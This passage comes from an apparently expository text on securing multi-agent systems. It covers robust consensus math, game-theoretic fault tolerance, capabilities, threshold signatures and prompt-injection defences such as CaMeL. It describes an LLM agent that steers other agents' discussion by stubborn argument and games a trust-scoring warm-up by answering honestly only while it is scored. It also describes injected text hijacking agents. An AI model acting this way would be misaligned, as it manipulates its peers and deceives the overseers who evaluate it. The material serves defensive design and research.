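Suppose the first team starts at 10 metres and the second at 20. All six robots are honest, but they trim with f = 1 as a precaution. Each robot in the first team hears 10, 10 and 20. It throws out the 20 as the highest value and a 10 as the lowest, and stays at 10. Each robot in the second team hears 20, 20 and 10 and stays at 20, so the two teams never meet.

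Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe this graph for any even number of agents. With a hundred agents in two teams of fifty, any two agents are connected by fifty independent paths, yet trimming a single value from each end still causes the same stalemate. The teams have many links between them, but each agent hears so few outsiders that trimming removes all of their reports.

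LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a different property, called robustness:

- A set of agents is **r-reachable** if at least one of its members has at least r neighbours outside the set.
- A network is **r-robust** if, for every two non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one of the two sets is r-reachable.

Each team of three is only 1-reachable, so the six-robot network is only 1-robust. The trimming rule is certain to work if the network is (2f+1)-robust and no honest agent has more than f compromised neighbours. Roughly, the proof compares the honest agents holding the highest value with those holding the lowest. Robustness means that one of these groups has a member with 2f+1 neighbours outside it. If it is the top group, at least f+1 of those neighbours are honest and hold lower values. Discarding the f lowest reports can't remove them all, so this agent's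 value falls. If it is the bottom group, the agent's value rises for the same reason. In both cases, the range shrinks.

Radio makes the problem easier, because a compromised agent that broadcasts has to tell all its neighbours the same thing. If the whole network contains at most f compromised agents, the exact requirement is (f+1, f+1)-robustness. This means that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, either every member of one set has at least f+1 neighbours outside its own set, or at least f+1 agents across the two sets have that many neighbours outside their own set.

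### What the rule costs

These guarantees require many links. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that even a network of n agents with every possible link is only n/2-robust, rounded up. Twenty fully linked robots are therefore 10-robust, so the (2f+1) guarantee covers four liars. They also proved that a network with an odd number of agents can reach the maximum only if more than half of its agents are all linked directly to one another. In a network of 21 robots, at least 12 must be linked this way. Designers can use fewer links if some agents are certain to be honest, or if agents relay messages over several hops, but the network must still be robust to some lower degree.

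Checking whether a finished network is robust is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for r of two or more, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. In networks with randomly placed links, robustness appears at the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. Their formula, which is exact only in the limit of very large networks, puts the threshold for 3-robustness among 1,000 agents at about 11 links each. The risk is greater in networks deliberately laid out in blocks, such as two warehouses with a few links between them.

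The rule also discards honest values. If only one robot can see that the near end of the aisle is blocked, and so proposes 50 metres, the others will discard its value as they would the liar's. Even with no liar present, the robots may settle on a value other than their true average. LeBlanc and colleagues defend this for cases where any value in the honest range is acceptable, such as sensors whose readings are all close together.

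Finally, someone has to choose f, and setting it too low lets false reports through. If the robots trim one value from each end but two liars both report 50, one false report survives every round and the honest robots drift to 50, as they did under plain averaging. Setting f too high is a problem in sparse networks, where an agent with 2f neighbours or fewer may discard everything it hears. In a fully linked group, it may do little harm. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, overestimated f for language-model agents and still got agreement in every trial. They also warn that a liar can evade the filter by staying inside the honest range.

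### Evidence from outside the messages

Dolev's limit assumes that agents can use only the messages they receive, but robots often have other evidence. A robot can use a camera to check whether another robot is where it claims to be, and a radio signal contains some information about the direction it came from. If ten supposed robots all transmit from the same spot, they are probably one attacker carrying out a Sybil attack.

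In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) analysed how much robots gain from evidence about which neighbours to trust. Each message arrives with a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is noisy but tends to be above one half for honest senders and below it for compromised ones. A robot subtracts one half from every score and keeps a running total for each neighbour. It averages only the values of neighbours whose total is zero or more.

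Single scores are often wrong, but the errors average out over many messages. If honest senders score d above one half on average, the chance of wrongly excluding one after k messages is at most e^(−2kd²). With an average score of 0.6, that is at most 14% after 100 messages and 0.25% after 300. With probability one, every robot eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly and keeps doing so. The honest agents can then still reach consensus when the compromised agents exceed half the connectivity, as long as the honest agents form a connected network among themselves.

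Early mistakes still affect the result, because a false value that enters the average stays there. Yemini and colleagues therefore have the robots watch one another for a while before they start averaging. Their bound on how far the attackers can shift the result shrinks exponentially with the length of this wait.

These results depend on the scores being informative and independent of one another. The radio method behind the scores detects fake robots invented by an attacker. A real robot that has been hijacked still transmits from its own position, so detecting it takes a different kind of evidence. The method is harder to apply to software agents, which usually have no physical signal to check. A later paper on the same approach, *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), likewise needs neither dense links nor a limit on the number of malicious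 robots, but it assumes that the set of malicious robots never changes.

### Stubborn neighbours among language models

Language-model agents mostly exchange arguments, and it isn't obvious how to drop the highest and lowest argument. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the mathematics of averaging still describes their discussions. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network where agents from several companies work together, and one company sets up its agent to push the group's decision in its favour. The agent does this by repeatedly arguing for the same answer, without breaking into the other agents.

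Their model comes from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, who used it to describe how people influence one another. An agent's opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In each round it becomes a mixture of three things:

new opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1−γ)α × current opinion + (1−γ)(1−α) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its initial view, and α is its resistance to changing its current view. The weights in the last term are its trust in each neighbour. When γ is zero for every agent, the rule is ordinary averaging consensus. A single agent with α = 1 then draws all the others to its opinion, even if they give it very little weight, just as the fifth robot drew the others to 50 metres.

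If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the attacker can pull the group only part of the way towards its own opinion. Let ψ = (1−γ)(1−α) / (1−α+γα) be the fraction of an honest agent's final opinion that comes from others. The attacker's share of the group's average opinion then depends on its position in the network. The worst case is an attacker at the centre of a star network, where all communication runs through it. Its share in a group of N agents is then 1/N + ψ(N−1)/N. With six agents and ψ = ½, the attacker's share is 58% at the centre of a star, 31% if everyone hears everyone and trusts all peers equally, and 23% at the edge of a star.

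The formulas point to three ways of making the group safer, and each has a price:

- **Add honest agents.** This dilutes the attacker but costs computing power. With equal trust, the attacker's share shrinks towards zero as the group grows, unless the attacker is at the centre of a star, where it never falls below ψ.
- **Make honest agents harder to persuade**, for example through their instructions. They then also find it harder to agree when they should, and a stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken does more damage.
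- **Trust the attacker less.** This avoids both problems but requires some way of telling who deserves trust.

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four, six and eight agents with one attacker, using six different language models. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. The attacker defended a wrong answer throughout. The researchers fitted the equation to the agents' stated opinions afterwards, without having told the agents to follow it. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the type of question. When they fitted it to the opening rounds only and predicted rounds eight to ten, it explained 77% to 97%. That test was fairly easy, because opinions had usually settled by then.

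To test the prediction about position, they counted how often honest agents in each layout began with the right answer but ended with a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker. By that measure, an attacker at the centre of a six-agent star succeeded 65% of the time, against 33% when everyone heard everyone and 24% at the edge of a star. The formulas predict this order. Larger groups generally resisted better, but size helped least when the attacker was at the centre. Telling honest agents to be stubborn and persuasive also helped, except with the smallest language model, Ministral 3 14B, which remained easy to sway.

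In the trust-adjusting defence, a central owner scores the agents on questions whose answers it already knows. It attaches a trust score to every message and tells the agents to follow trusted agents over a simple majority. In the "warm-up" version, the owner sets the scores from ten practice questions and then freezes them. In the "sparse" version, all agents start with the same score and the owner updates it on a random fifth of the real questions. A combined version does both. Abedini and colleagues also tried an attacker that knows when the warm-up is happening and answers honestly until it ends. The table gives the attacker's success rate.

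| Language model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker games it | Combined, attacker games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The defence mostly works well against a simple attacker, but frozen scores are much worse than no defence against one that answers correctly during the warm-up to earn a high score. The owner squares each agent's accuracy to get its score, so an attacker with ten correct answers out of ten gets 1 while an honest agent with eight gets 0.64, and the other agents are told to follow the higher score.

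The combined version, which Abedini and colleagues present as an effective countermeasure, works better than frozen scores. But for three of the five language models, the attacker did better against it than against a group with no defence. The defence also needs an owner who holds an answer key and controls everyone's trust scores, and an open network of competing companies may not have such an owner. An attacker that answers honestly on everything except the one decision it is targeting would be even harder to catch, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

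## Proofs for groups that mix selfish and malicious agents

The proofs so far treat every agent as either honest or compromised. An agent with a self-interested owner may be neither, because the owner can reprogram it whenever breaking the rules would benefit the owner.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes thirty co-workers who back up one another's home computers. Each could save disk space by secretly deleting the others' backups while relying on them to keep his or her own. An agreement protocol for thirty machines can tolerate nine compromised ones, but here all thirty co-workers have the same reason to cheat.

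Economists deal with self-interest by designing rules that people gain from following. The usual test is whether the rules lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

This test doesn't cover agents that ignore their payoffs. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of negotiators. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 each and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so staying is an equilibrium. But an attacker who takes over one negotiator can make it leave, which reduces the payoff of all the others to 0 if they stay.

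### Rules that hold whatever k agents do

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) designs rules for n agents, up to k of which may be faulty. Nobody knows which agents are faulty or what they will do. They may be making mistakes or trying to wreck the outcome, so the theory also covers compromised agents.

In a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each agent's recommended action is best for it no matter what up to k other agents do, as long as the rest follow their own recommendations. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 0, while in a group of n agents, setting k = n−1 requires each agent's action to be best no matter what all the others do.

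A stable equilibrium can still produce a bad outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, whatever the others bid. But one compromised bidder can outbid everyone and take the item from the bidder who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to stay acceptable when any k agents depart from their recommended actions.

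One of Eliaz's schemes can be used to give an apartment to the neediest applicant. The applicants know who that is, but the organiser doesn't. Each applicant would most like to win, would otherwise like the neediest to win, and would rather see the apartment stay empty than go to anyone else. With five applicants and k = 1, each names a winner under these rules:

- If at least four name the same person, that person wins.
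- If exactly three do, that person still wins, unless the other two agree on somebody outside their pair, who then wins instead.
- Otherwise the organiser usually keeps the apartment. An exception to this rule makes split votes unstable.

Suppose Ann is the neediest and the self-interested applicants all name her. One compromised applicant can't change the result alone. A self-interested applicant gains nothing by siding with it, because the pair can only give the apartment to a third person, and he would rather Ann had it.

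Eliaz proved that rules of this kind work for a wide range of goals if n is at least 3 and k is less than n/2 − 1. A group of five agents can therefore tolerate one faulty agent, and a group of seven can tolerate two. The organiser, who collects the votes, must be trustworthy.

The goal also has to meet two conditions. The first, which Eliaz calls k-monotonicity, applies when a change in the agents' preferences makes an outcome unacceptable. There must then be some alternative that at least k+1 agents used to rank no higher than that outcome and that at least one of them now prefers to it. With this condition, the rules can ignore objections from groups of k or fewer agents, who might all be faulty. The second condition is that an outcome must be acceptable if all but one agent rank it first. A goal such as "do whatever agent 3 wants" fails for any k above zero, since agent 3 may be the faulty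 one.

The scheme can still go wrong when nobody is compromised. Suppose all five applicants name Bob, who isn't needy. No single applicant can change the outcome, because the other four votes decide it, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Eliaz considers such outcomes unstable, because an applicant who expects one other person to switch to Ann has a reason to switch too. But he admits that this depends on what applicants believe about one another. For the same reason, rules built for k faulty agents may fail if everyone knows that the true limit is k−1. Here, applicants who are certain that nobody else will switch have no reason to abandon Bob.

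Eliaz also assumes that the agents know one another's preferences. Later work extends the approach to agents with private information. It keeps the same limit on faulty agents but adds conditions on which agents know what.

### A backup service for selfish users

Aiyer and colleagues sort machines into three types, whose initials give the BAR model its name. Byzantine machines may do anything. Altruistic machines follow the protocol even when cheating would benefit them. Rational machines depart from it only when they gain by it. The design doesn't need altruistic machines, and it tolerates f Byzantine machines in a group of 3f+2, one more machine than PBFT needs.

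The backup service BAR-B runs on a version of PBFT changed so that following the protocol is each rational owner's best choice. Cheating is easiest to punish when it leaves signed evidence. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it broke its promise.

A machine that stays silent leaves no such evidence, so at the lowest level of the system, each machine refuses service to any other that fails to send an expected message. The service sends storage requests through the whole replicated group, so that a quorum can certify that no reply came. This works only if honest replies arrive within a known time.

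A machine can also exploit choices that the protocol allows. In one step of PBFT-like protocols, a machine may send a short "timed out" notice instead of a copy of the request, and nobody can prove that the request wasn't late. Aiyer and colleagues balance the effort that such choices take, so that sending the notice saves none. Machines can also impose extra work, called penance, on a machine they judge to be late.

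The prototype handled 15 requests per second. It backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three of them failed.

The model counts colluding machines as Byzantine, so the fault limit is easier to exceed than it looks. Another intended user group is a dormitory of 500 students, where the limit is 166 machines. If 167 students installed the same cheating program and coordinated through it, the guarantee would no longer apply, even though no machine had been hacked.

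### Colluders, saboteurs and the missing mediator

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows for collusion by setting separate limits on the number of colluders and the number of agents with unknown aims. A set of strategies is **k-resilient** if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. It is **t-immune** if up to t agents can do anything without making the others worse off. The strategies of Halpern's negotiators are k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

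A **(k,t)-robust** equilibrium combines the two properties. For any coalition C of up to k agents and any separate set T of up to t agents:

- whatever T does, every agent outside T gets at least its normal payoff if the others follow the protocol;
- whatever T does, no member of C gains if C departs from the protocol.

A Nash equilibrium is a (1,0)-robust equilibrium, and for other values a robust equilibrium may not exist. Robustness is easier to achieve with a trusted mediator, who collects everyone's messages and tells each agent what to do. For example, the commander can pass on an order by telling the mediator, who tells all the lieutenants.

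*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows when agents can replace the mediator by sending messages among themselves. The table applies the paper's thresholds to two colluders and one malicious agent. "Approximate" means that an agent might still gain by cheating, but the designer can make that gain as small as desired.

| Agents needed | With k = 2, t = 1 | What else the agents need | Result |
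|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k+3t | 10 | Nothing | Exact |
| More than 2k+3t | 8 | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exact |
| More than 2k+2t | 7 | A channel that sends everyone the same message | Approximate |
| More than k+3t | 6 | Cryptography | Approximate |
| More than k+t | 4 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximate |

With no colluders, the top row gives the familiar 3f+1. For every row except the last, Abraham and colleagues proved that smaller groups with the same resources can't always replace the mediator, although they can in some games. All the schemes assume that nobody can intercept messages between two agents.

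A punishment is a way for the other agents to leave everyone worse off than if all had cooperated, even when k+t agents refuse to take part. Having a punishment lowers the requirement for colluders from 3k to 2k but leaves the requirement for malicious agents at 3t. One proof explains the difference by treating the rational agent as a Byzantine one "that is afraid of being detected". Malicious agents aren't deterred by the threat of punishment, so the other agents have to outnumber them.

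The 2006 results also assumed that messages arrive on time. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) extended them to networks without reliable deadlines, and one of its proofs requires more than 3k+4t agents. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) requires only three agents when messages arrive on time and four when they may not, if the designer can change the agents' options. It requires so few because it uses a weaker test, which ignores coalitions whose members would betray one another.

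That weaker test is risky when one attacker controls several agents, because hijacked agents won't betray their controller. The 2006 definition covers this case by requiring that no coalition member gains, a condition chosen partly because a single player might "hijack" the others and keep the profit.

### The price of malice

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) asked how much damage malicious agents do to a group of selfish agents. They define the price of malice as the total cost in the worst equilibrium with b malicious agents, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium with none. Both totals are measured relative to the best possible plan and exclude the malicious agents' own costs.

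The example is a grid of n computers, each linked to its neighbours. Each computer's owner can pay 1 for anti-virus software or risk a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach. If a computer belongs to a connected patch of m unprotected computers, its owner's expected loss is L × m/n. Protection is therefore worth buying once the patch is larger than n/L. Malicious owners claim to have protection but don't, so their computers link patches that neighbouring owners believe are separate.

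If 10,000 computers form a 100-by-100 grid, L = 100, and every second column is protected, then each unprotected column is a patch of 100 computers whose owners each expect to lose exactly 1. Nobody gains by switching. The table compares the total cost of this arrangement with that of others from the same model.

| Situation | Total cost |
|---|---|
| A central planner leaves only small square patches unprotected | About 4,600 |
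| Selfish owners, no liars | 10,000 |
| Selfish owners, unaware of 10 liars | About 21,100 |
| Selfish owners, unaware of 49 liars | About 257,000 |
| Selfish owners, afraid of 10 liars | About 5,900 |

Ten liars, one in each of ten neighbouring protected columns, join eleven unprotected columns into one patch. An infection anywhere in the patch then reaches about eleven times as many computers, so each of them is about eleven times as likely to catch the virus. Moscibroda and colleagues proved that the price of malice grows roughly as 1 + b²/L, where b is the number of liars, when the liars are few and the owners don't know about them. Once b reaches L/2 − 1, which is 49 here, the liars can join all the columns.

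In the last row, the owners know that there are ten liars but not where they are, and each plans for the worst placement. It is then stable for them to protect about ten more computers in each unprotected column, which cuts the column into short strips. The extra 500 or so installations reduce expected infection losses from 5,000 to about 450, even with the liars present. Moscibroda and colleagues call this benefit the Fear Factor. The same ten liars can more than double the total cost or cut it by two-fifths, depending on what the owners know.

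This is a fragile reason for optimism because it requires the owners to know the number of liars and be extremely cautious, and other stable arrangements may cost more. The proof shows that the benefit is at most a factor of 48/√π (about 27), but not that any network comes close to it. Two liars can also repeatedly claim to have added or removed protection and so keep the owners from ever settling on a choice.

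*Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2007) found a similar "windfall of malice" in congestion games, where selfish users choose routes and slow one another down. When a malicious player takes over part of the traffic, the remaining users can be better off. *Fear in Mediation* tried to produce this benefit without an attacker by using a mediator to advise the players. This succeeded in some games, but the paper proves that no mediator can improve on the best Nash equilibrium in a large class of games that includes those congestion games.

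Changing the network may be more dependable than relying on selfish agents' fear of malicious ones. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* shows that, even with malicious nodes present, a designer who chooses the links can make the waste from uncoordinated protection as small as desired if the network is large enough.

### Unknown payoffs and uncertain numbers

Many of these schemes work only if the designer knows what the agents want. Suppose several rival firms each hold one share of a secret, and recovering it takes all the shares. Every firm wants the secret but would gain more if its rivals didn't learn it. In a single exchange, each firm would do better to withhold its own share and read the others'.

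The 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues solves this with repeated exchanges of fresh shares, some of them decoys. Each round is real with probability α, and nobody can tell whether a round is real until the shares have been revealed. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop permanently. Let U be a firm's payoff if everyone learns the secret and M its best payoff from cheating, and suppose it gets nothing if nobody learns the secret. A firm that withholds its share earns at most αM on average, so it cooperates as long as α is no greater than U/M.

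A designer who believes that U is 10 and M is 20 can set α to one half. If a buyer secretly offers one firm 100 for exclusive knowledge, cheating earns that firm 50 on average and the scheme fails. Although the scheme resists coalitions of up to n−1 profit-seekers, a single compromised firm that only wants to stop the others can defeat it even more easily, by withholding its share in the first round. Requiring fewer shares would help against sabotage, but a smaller group could then pool its shares and read the secret.

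Real users also don't always behave as the payoffs that designers assign them would predict. Halpern cites measurements of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where contributing brought no obvious reward. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, as simple self-interest would predict, but the top 1% of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses. This unexpected sharing helped the network, but designers can't count on such deviations being helpful.

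The limit on irrational agents is equally hard to know. Large groups offer some protection. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) cites a result by Gradwohl and Reingold that, in certain large games, an honest player's equilibrium payoff hardly changes as long as the number of Byzantine players stays below a threshold. But a software flaw shared by many agents can compromise enough of them to exceed the threshold as easily in a large group as in a small one.

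### Penalties that miss the attacker

A designer can require every owner to put down a deposit and confiscate it if the owner's agent breaks the rules. If the deposit is D and the chance of proving a violation is p, a purely self-interested owner will not cheat for a gain smaller than pD. A deposit of $10,000 with a 50% chance of proof deters cheating worth up to $5,000. Accountable protocols raise p for some violations, because contradictory signed messages are proof.

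The calculation fails when somebody else controls the agent. If a dishonest supplier hijacks a company's purchasing agent to make $3,000, the supplier keeps the money and the company loses the deposit. A larger deposit doesn't deter the supplier, and it may even attract attackers, since a competitor could hijack the agent just to make the company forfeit the deposit. Reputation has the same weakness, because a hijacked agent acts under its owner's good name.

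Deposits give owners a reason to protect their agents, but it may be a weak one. If better security cuts the yearly chance of a hijacking from 5% to 1%, the company in this example saves an average of $200 a year in lost deposits. The deposit gives it no reason to spend more than that on the improvement, even if a hijacking would cost the other participants far more than $10,000.

Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that Byzantine players do not respond to financial incentives, so the only remedy is often to keep them out or limit their number. Aiyer and colleagues allow for fines and contractual penalties against the owners of misbehaving machines, but their protocols don't need these for safety or liveness. A hijacked machine in their system counts towards the Byzantine limit, however large a fine its owner would face.

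## Formal limits on what one agent is allowed to do

A bank that pays out no more than $10,000 a day applies that limit even to a thief who acts through somebody else's agent. A deposit doesn't deter this thief, because the agent's owner would lose it. Limits like the bank's need no vote, but something outside the agent must enforce them, because an attacker who controls an agent can ignore any rule that the agent applies to itself.

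In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege for both users and programs. They also recommended separating privileges, so that an important action needs two keys and nobody holds both.

### How a compiler destroyed the billing records

Giving each program a sensible list of permissions isn't always enough. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described in 1988 an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

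1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.
3. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging notes.
4. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the notes.
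5. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

Programming the compiler to reject the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

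Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. A capability can also specify the permitted action, such as writing. Under this scheme, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for only the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the file that will receive the notes. A user who knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it can't make the compiler write to it.

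Most systems instead keep a list of who may use each object. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that these access control lists are fundamentally different from capabilities.

A payments agent that pays every invoice other agents forward is a confused deputy too. The bank checks the payments agent's permission but isn't told that the request came from the quotes agent, which has none. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, makes the same comparison and advises designers to treat every agent as possibly compromised.

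With capabilities, the orders agent could send the payments agent a token that lets it pay Alder up to $900 for order 7. The quotes agent could not produce such a token. But the company would also have to remove the payments agent's general access to the account, or another agent could still persuade it to use that access.

### Tokens that can only shrink

An agent that hands part of its job to another should be able to pass on part of its authority, but never more than it has. Tokens called macaroons do this with message authentication codes, the keyed codes that PBFT uses in place of most signatures.

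The bank computes the first code from a secret key and the token's serial number. To add a restriction such as "only Alder", the holder uses the current code as the key for a new code covering the restriction, and passes on only the new code. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way but can't remove any, because nobody can work backwards from a new code to the old one. When someone presents the token, the bank repeats the calculations from its secret key and checks that every restriction is met.

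Even if each token an agent hands out has a lower spending limit than its own, the tokens together can exceed that limit. If an agent with a $10,000 limit gives two helpers tokens for $8,000 each, the helpers could spend $16,000 in total. To prevent this, the bank has to count both helpers' spending against the original $10,000.

### What one purchasing agent can cost

Suppose the purchasing company has $400,000 in the bank and can order up to $250,000 of goods on credit. At first, the orders agent can order anything and the payments agent can pay anyone. The company then adds three limits, which the bank and its ordering system enforce:

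- **A spending cap.** The orders agent can order at most $10,000 of goods a day, and the payments agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day.
- **An expiry time.** Both agents' tokens expire after seven days. A person renews them only after checking the week's transactions against deliveries.
- **Two-agent approval.** An order above $500 also needs the budget agent's signature, and a payment above $500 also needs the orders agent's. Each agent can handle smaller amounts alone, up to $1,000 a day.

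The table gives the most that an attacker could cost the company by using one agent's own powers.

| Compromised agent | What it can do | No limits | Cap only | Cap and expiry | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Read suppliers' websites, report prices | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Budget | Read the accounts, check quotes | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Orders | Order goods on credit | $250,000 | $250,000 in 25 days | $70,000 | $7,000 |
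| Payments | Pay from the bank account | $400,000 | $400,000 in 40 days | $70,000 | $7,000 |

By itself, the cap only slows the loss. The expiry time limits the total loss, but only because a person checks the transactions before renewing the tokens. Automatic renewal would also renew a thief's token. An attacker who controls both the orders and payments agents can bypass the approval rule for payments and take up to $77,000: $70,000 in payments and $7,000 in small orders.

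The zeros leave out indirect harm. The budget agent could leak the company's accounts to a competitor, and the quotes agent could report inflated prices that the other agents accept. Two-agent approval doesn't catch a false price if both approvers rely on the same quote, but the $10,000 daily cap still limits the loss. If the company needs goods worth $6,000 a day at fair prices, it can overpay by at most $4,000 a day, or $28,000 before a weekly review compares the prices with the market.

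Honest agents pay for these limits too. An urgent order for $12,000 now has to wait for a person, even when nothing is wrong.

### Keys that no single agent holds

The approval rule relies on the bank to check for two signatures. Cryptography can build the same rule into the signing key, so that at least t of the n agents must cooperate to use it.

The starting point is secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of the four purchasing agents should be able to recover it. The company picks a random line that passes through 7 at position 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each agent the line's height at one of the positions 1 to 4. Numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0, so the four shares are 10, 2, 5 and 8. Two points determine a line, so any two agents can work out the secret. One agent alone learns nothing about it, because for every secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one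 line through that agent's point. To require t agents instead of two, the company uses a curve that takes t points to determine.

Whoever puts the shares together has the whole key and can sign anything. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each agent use its share to make a partial signature on one particular payment. Anyone can combine t of these partial signatures into a single ordinary signature.

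This works because recovering the secret takes only weighted addition. For the agents at positions 1 and 2, the secret is twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. In suitable signature schemes, the same weights combine the partial signatures, so nobody ever assembles the key.

Suppose a signature requires t of n agents, and f of the agents are compromised. To stop the compromised agents from signing by themselves, t must be greater than f. To stop them from blocking signatures by refusing to take part, t must be no greater than n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, so three is the minimum number of agents needed to tolerate one compromised agent.

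A threshold signature scheme can tolerate one compromised agent with three agents and a threshold of two. PBFT needs a fourth agent because it also makes the agents agree, which a threshold signature doesn't do. The compromised agent could therefore sign a payment to Alder with one honest agent and a conflicting payment to Birch with the other. The protection also disappears if somebody steals enough key shares to meet the threshold, as thieves have done with the keys of some cryptocurrency services.

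### Agents on machines that nobody trusts

Whoever runs the computer that hosts an agent can usually read the agent's memory and change its code. If the purchasing company sent an agent to run on a supplier's server, the supplier could read the highest price the company would pay.

Secure multi-party computation lets several machines calculate with a secret that none of them can read. The company splits the maximum price into shares and puts one on each of several suppliers' servers. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its shares of them. The results are shares of the sum, because the shares are points on lines and adding two lines gives another line. Multiplying is harder because the product of two lines is a curve that takes more points to determine, so the servers have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line.

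*Possible Attacks on and Countermeasures for Secure Multi-Agent Computation* applies this to groups of agents that move from host to host. The scheme works as long as fewer than a third of the agents are on malicious hosts, so a group of ten can tolerate three. Before each move, the agents replace their shares with fresh ones for the same secrets, which stops an attacker from collecting enough shares over time to recover the secrets. The new hosts also take a majority vote on the agents' code, so a corrupted version isn't carried over.

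An attacker who exceeds the limit on faulty hosts can gain full control of the group. Attackers can also reach the limit by knocking honest hosts offline, because a host that doesn't answer is no more useful to the group than a malicious one.

Each time the agents move, the new set of hosts might contain too many malicious ones. If a tenth of a large pool of hosts is malicious and ten agents choose hosts at random, the number of malicious hosts exceeds the group's limit about 1.3% of the time. Over ten moves, the chance of this happening at least once is about 12%. With 31 agents, the risk per move falls to about 1 in 8,000, but communication rises almost tenfold because it grows with the square of the group's size.

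### Separating the plan from the data

Text on a supplier's page can hijack a language-model agent and make it misuse its permissions, even if no one has broken into its host. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting where it can go.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a simple version that uses two language models. A planner sees the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A reader processes untrusted text but can't use tools.

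*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) points out a flaw, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the reader return a different address. The planner's steps are all correct, but the document goes to the attacker.

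Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before anyone reads the untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the reader when it needs something from untrusted text, and it never shows the planner the answer.
3. The interpreter labels every value, and each result carries forward the labels of the values it came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the labels record a value's sources and who may read it.
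4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Bob's address gets a label showing that it came from the notes. If the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops the message or asks the user to approve it.

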